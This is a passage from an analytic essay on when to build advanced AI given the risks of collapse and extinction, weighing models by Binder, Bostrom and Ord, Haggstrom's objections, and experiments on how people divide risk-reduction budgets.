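| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
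| Collapse, always permanent | 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years | 89% |
| Collapse, nine in ten recover | 0.5%, of which 0.05% permanent | 0.5% | 37 years | 98% |

The last row assumes that a recovered civilisation has the same prospects as the one that collapsed, so only permanent collapses count as losses. If a recovered civilisation were a tenth less likely to handle AI well, the AI risk worth accepting would rise from 0.5% to about 0.9%. Someone who thinks every collapse is final should accept almost ten times as much AI risk as someone who expects recovery from nine in ten.

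The speed of safety research matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year. Someone who thought every collapse was final should build AI at any risk below 33%, so they should build it immediately. If civilisation recovered from nine collapses in ten, the threshold would be 4.8%, which would take 144 years to reach.

The model also assumes that safe AI ends the danger of collapse. If it only halved that danger, the other half would remain whenever people built it, so waiting would add half as much risk, and the 4.8% would become 2.4%. If AI did nothing to prevent collapse, the danger of collapse would be no reason to hurry.

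A race to build AI could have the opposite effect by making the wait more dangerous. In the earlier example, the hazard of collapse rose to 4% a year in the last three years before advanced AI. If it stayed at 4% throughout the wait, the acceptable AI risk would be 29% if civilisation had no chance of recovering from a collapse, and 3.8% if it recovered nine times in ten.

### Governments with their own survival at stake

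A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it sees a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, the formula implies that it should build AI once the risk from AI has fallen to 1/11, or about 9%. If that risk starts at 20%, the government would wait only 8 years. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity as a whole would do better to wait 30 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to 1%.

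Because of this difference, better safety research could sometimes do harm. Suppose a new technique lowers AI risk from 12% to 8% and its inventors publish it. A threatened government that would have held back at 12% now builds the AI, and everyone faces an 8% risk that waiting could have reduced much further. Publishing would still help if the government was going to build the AI anyway.

The same reasoning gives a further argument for preventing war. A government that feels safe has less reason to take risks with AI, so a lasting peace could lower the risk from AI as well as the risk of collapse.

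Fear of a rival could shorten the wait even more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though standard investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will put off a decision. It models the race as a contest to act before one's rival does. In Binder's model, nobody else can build the AI first, so waiting always gives people time to make it safer. But if a less careful rival would build it next year, a government that waits may get the drawbacks of delay and none of its benefits.

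### One percentage point a year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the same costs and benefits using Toby Ord's estimates. It assumes that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that safety research would take about 50 years to solve the problem, which leads to its guess that the research removes one percentage point of AI risk a year. It compares this with the state risks that build up while people wait. Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

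The 0.003% a year covers only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out every collapse from which people recover. According to the essay, people could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk, since 1,000 × 0.003% is only 3%. But at a collapse hazard of 0.5% a year, civilisation would have a 99% chance of collapsing at least once in that time.

Even so, including collapse doesn't reverse the advice to wait another year. With an AI risk of 20%, a 0.5% annual risk of permanent collapse adds 0.4 of a percentage point to the total risk for each year of waiting, or 0.04 of a point if civilisation recovers from nine in ten collapses. Both are smaller than the essay's guess of a one-point reduction from a year of safety research. The advice would change only if that research were much less productive.

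The essay assumes that the risk falls steadily, which favours waiting until it is nearly gone. One reader doubted that assumption, because cutting the risk from 2% to 1% should be much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. In Binder's model, each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the gains shrink and the model favours a shorter wait.

The essay gives other new technologies as a stronger reason for haste. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other dangers from technology, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8% over the century, close to the 10% for AI. A safe superintelligent AI that arrived first might protect people from all of these. Spread evenly, 8% a century is less than 0.1% a year, which still favours waiting if a year of research removes a whole percentage point of AI risk. But these risks won't be spread evenly. A delay that lasted just long enough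 for anyone to be able to make a lethal virus at home would add far more risk than an average year of waiting.

### Timing for people alive today

Bostrom reaches a much more impatient conclusion by counting only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left to live on average. A safe superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy as long as

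(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

The risk of collapse barely affects this result. The 40 years reflect ordinary deaths from age and disease. Adding a 0.5% annual chance of a collapse that killed everyone would lower life expectancy without AI to about 33 years and raise the threshold only from 97.1% to 97.6%. The threshold depends far more on how long people would live after superintelligence. If superintelligence added just 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%.

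The 97% applies to a choice between building AI now and never building it. When people can wait for AI to become safer, Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form as Binder's, with deaths among living people in place of extinction:

x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, people should build AI once the risk reaches 19.4%. If the risk starts at 20%, that means waiting three to four months, whereas the recommended wait in Binder's model was 30 years.

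The wait is this short partly because the model uses a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, which implies that about 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. With that rate in the formula, the acceptable AI risk falls from 19.4% to about 6%, and the wait grows to about 11 years. The true figure for the acceptable risk is somewhat higher than 6%, because people's risk of dying rises as they age.

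Collapse also matters more at the lower death rate. If a collapse delayed AI by 200 years, people alive today would lose the chance of a 1,400-year life just as surely as if humanity had gone extinct. Adding a 0.5% yearly risk of collapse therefore raises the AI risk worth accepting from about 6% to 11%. Humanity's later recovery would matter a lot to someone who cares about its whole future, but hardly at all to someone who cares only about people now living.

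Bostrom tests his result with several additions:

- **A preference for benefits that come sooner.** This makes distant centuries of life less valuable and usually favours waiting. With a discount of 3% a year, the 19.4% above becomes 15.7%, and the wait grows to about two and a half years.
- **A better life after AI.** This favours building sooner, but the effect levels off once the future looks much better than the present.
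- **Dislike of gambling with one's life.** Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. With a typical figure from health economics for how fast extra years lose value, the 97% threshold falls only to about 93%.
- **Faster safety research on the finished system.** Researchers could learn most in the first months after AGI exists, when they could test the real thing. The best plan is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

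He expects that if AI changes death rates in that last stage, just before its full release, it will probably raise them, for example by spreading biological weapons or setting off a major war. Doubling the yearly risk of death during the pause, to 1 in 20, shortens the best pause only modestly. He also warns that a badly run pause could move AI development into secret or military projects.

### Objections to counting only the living

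In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations, especially because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that they matter. Bostrom acknowledges that he is examining one moral view and leaving the wider one for later. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom recommend haste while denying that he has recommended anything. Bostrom has since answered similar complaints by saying that he would not endorse the view he examined on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible position.

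A little concern for the future would justify a much longer wait. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. In the example with a wait of three to four months, they could then wait more than 10 years, and the AI risk they faced at the end would be about 7% instead of 19.4%. Ten years of delay reduces life expectancy so little in this model because the expected gains from safer AI make up for many of the deaths during the wait.

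Haggstrom's second complaint is that the calculation counts how long and how well people live, but mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but argues that the old caring about the young roughly balances the young caring about the old, which leaves out anyone not yet born.

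Another question is who should decide. Unlike a patient, who can refuse a risky operation, people who don't want superintelligence would face its risks along with everyone else. Haggstrom thinks that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, though he admits that the old and sick have more to gain from haste than the young and healthy.

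Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of doom could also stand for the expected share of people whom AI kills. One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Few people who find the original gamble tempting would agree to that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such choices.

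Other ways of valuing the same risks lead to nearly the opposite advice. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a representative person would want massive spending on AI safety even if catastrophe were unlikely, and in some cases would prefer that nobody build transformative AI. I find the objections to the 97% figure convincing, but they don't refute Bostrom's simpler point that people who might have lived will die during a delay.

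### What removing each risk would achieve

In the base case, making AI completely safe would raise the chance of avoiding both disasters from 72% to 90%, while making collapse impossible would raise it only to 80%. But the comparison depends on which outcome one measures. The table assumes that a collapse kills 5 billion of 8 billion people, that civilisation recovers from nine in ten collapses, and that it then faces the same 20% risk from AI.

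| What one counts | Both risks present | AI made safe | Collapse made impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding both disasters | 72% | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of avoiding a permanent disaster | 79.2% | 99% | 80% |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 1.94 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.6 billion |

Making AI safe is worth about 25 times as much as preventing collapse if only permanent disasters matter, and about four times as much if the measure is lives now at stake.

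Nobody can remove either risk completely, so it is more useful to compare small reductions. The chance of avoiding both disasters is (1 − c)(1 − q), where c is the chance of collapse and q is the AI risk if no collapse comes first. With c at 10% and q at 20%, taking one percentage point off q adds 0.9 points to this chance, and taking one point off c adds 0.8. These effects are so close that cost will usually decide which risk to reduce. If a billion dollars could take either one point off the AI risk or two points off the chance of collapse, spending it on collapse would add 1.6 points instead of 0.9, though someone who counted only permanent disasters would still spend it on AI.

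### How people divide a budget

People who make these choices by intuition tend to make a particular kind of mistake. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among efforts to reduce three independent threats to humanity. They told participants how likely each disaster was and how much the money would lower that likelihood. The aim was to maximise the chance of surviving all three, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

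Because the chances multiply, money does more good against the likelier disaster. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%. The overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% in the first case and 3.2% in the second. Elga and colleagues proved that the best allocation depends on one ratio for each risk:

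chance of surviving the risk ÷ improvement that the whole budget would buy.

The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio, and to other risks only if the budget is large enough to close the gap between their ratios.

The 2,072 participants who passed the checks spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the likeliest disasters. They responded to how much good the money would do, but in a simple formula the researchers fitted to the choices in their first experiment, the chance of survival had only about a quarter of the weight it had in the best allocations. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling people how many times the full budget would multiply each chance of survival didn't help either, and mostly made the task harder to understand.

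The same mistake would do less harm in the base case. Suppose a budget could lower either the AI risk or the chance of collapse by five percentage points. Dividing the chance of avoiding each disaster by that reduction gives 0.8/0.05 = 16 for AI and 0.9/0.05 = 18 for collapse. AI has the lower ratio, so all the money should go to AI. That gives a 76.5% chance of avoiding both disasters, compared with 76.3% for an even split and 76.0% for spending everything on collapse. The experiment produced larger errors because its chances of survival ranged from 1% to 99%. Its participants were also members of the public, and each extra dollar did as much good as the last. In reality, the cheapest measures are usually taken first, so later dollars do less good, which is a good reason to spend something on each risk.

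*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game with more realistic odds. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing their whole bonus and any further earnings. They could pay to reduce the risk, but they too misallocated their money. Governments don't get the repeated practice that such games offer, so their decisions could be worse.

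Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to judge each project separately. For AI and collapse, comparing budgets this way would also show how much of the benefit depends on the odds of recovery.

### If AI arrives soon

The sooner we expect advanced AI, the less urgent it is to prevent other disasters, because they have less time to happen before it arrives. If the risk of such a disaster is 0.5% a year, the chance of one occurring before AI arrives is less than a third as high if AI is 15 years away as it is if AI is 50 years away.

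This argument assumes that AI will change the world so thoroughly that earlier work on other risks stops mattering. The Industrial Revolution is a reason to doubt that, because people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it began probably improved the industrial societies that followed. A treaty that prevented nuclear war before AI arrived could also keep preventing one afterwards, or help rival governments trust each other enough to agree on how to use AI. Food stockpiles and well-protected power grids would still be useful if AI turned out to be safe but wars continued.

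If AI is coming in five years, researchers also have only five years to make it safer, so money spent on safety now may be especially valuable. But some projects would take too long to help. Training a new generation of researchers over 15 years makes little sense for someone who expects AI in five, though a quick agreement between governments to delay building it might allow enough time for the training.

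### Why a lower AI figure is no reason to welcome collapse

Doubling the chance of collapse in the base case, from 10% to 20%, would lower the chance of extinction by AI from 18% to 16%. But if nine in ten collapsed civilisations recovered and faced the same danger again, the chance that AI would ever cause extinction would fall only from 19.8% to 19.6%. If each collapse killed 5 billion people, doubling the chance of collapse would add about 340 million expected deaths among people now alive. An agreement to delay building AI could give researchers more time without the deaths a collapse would cause.
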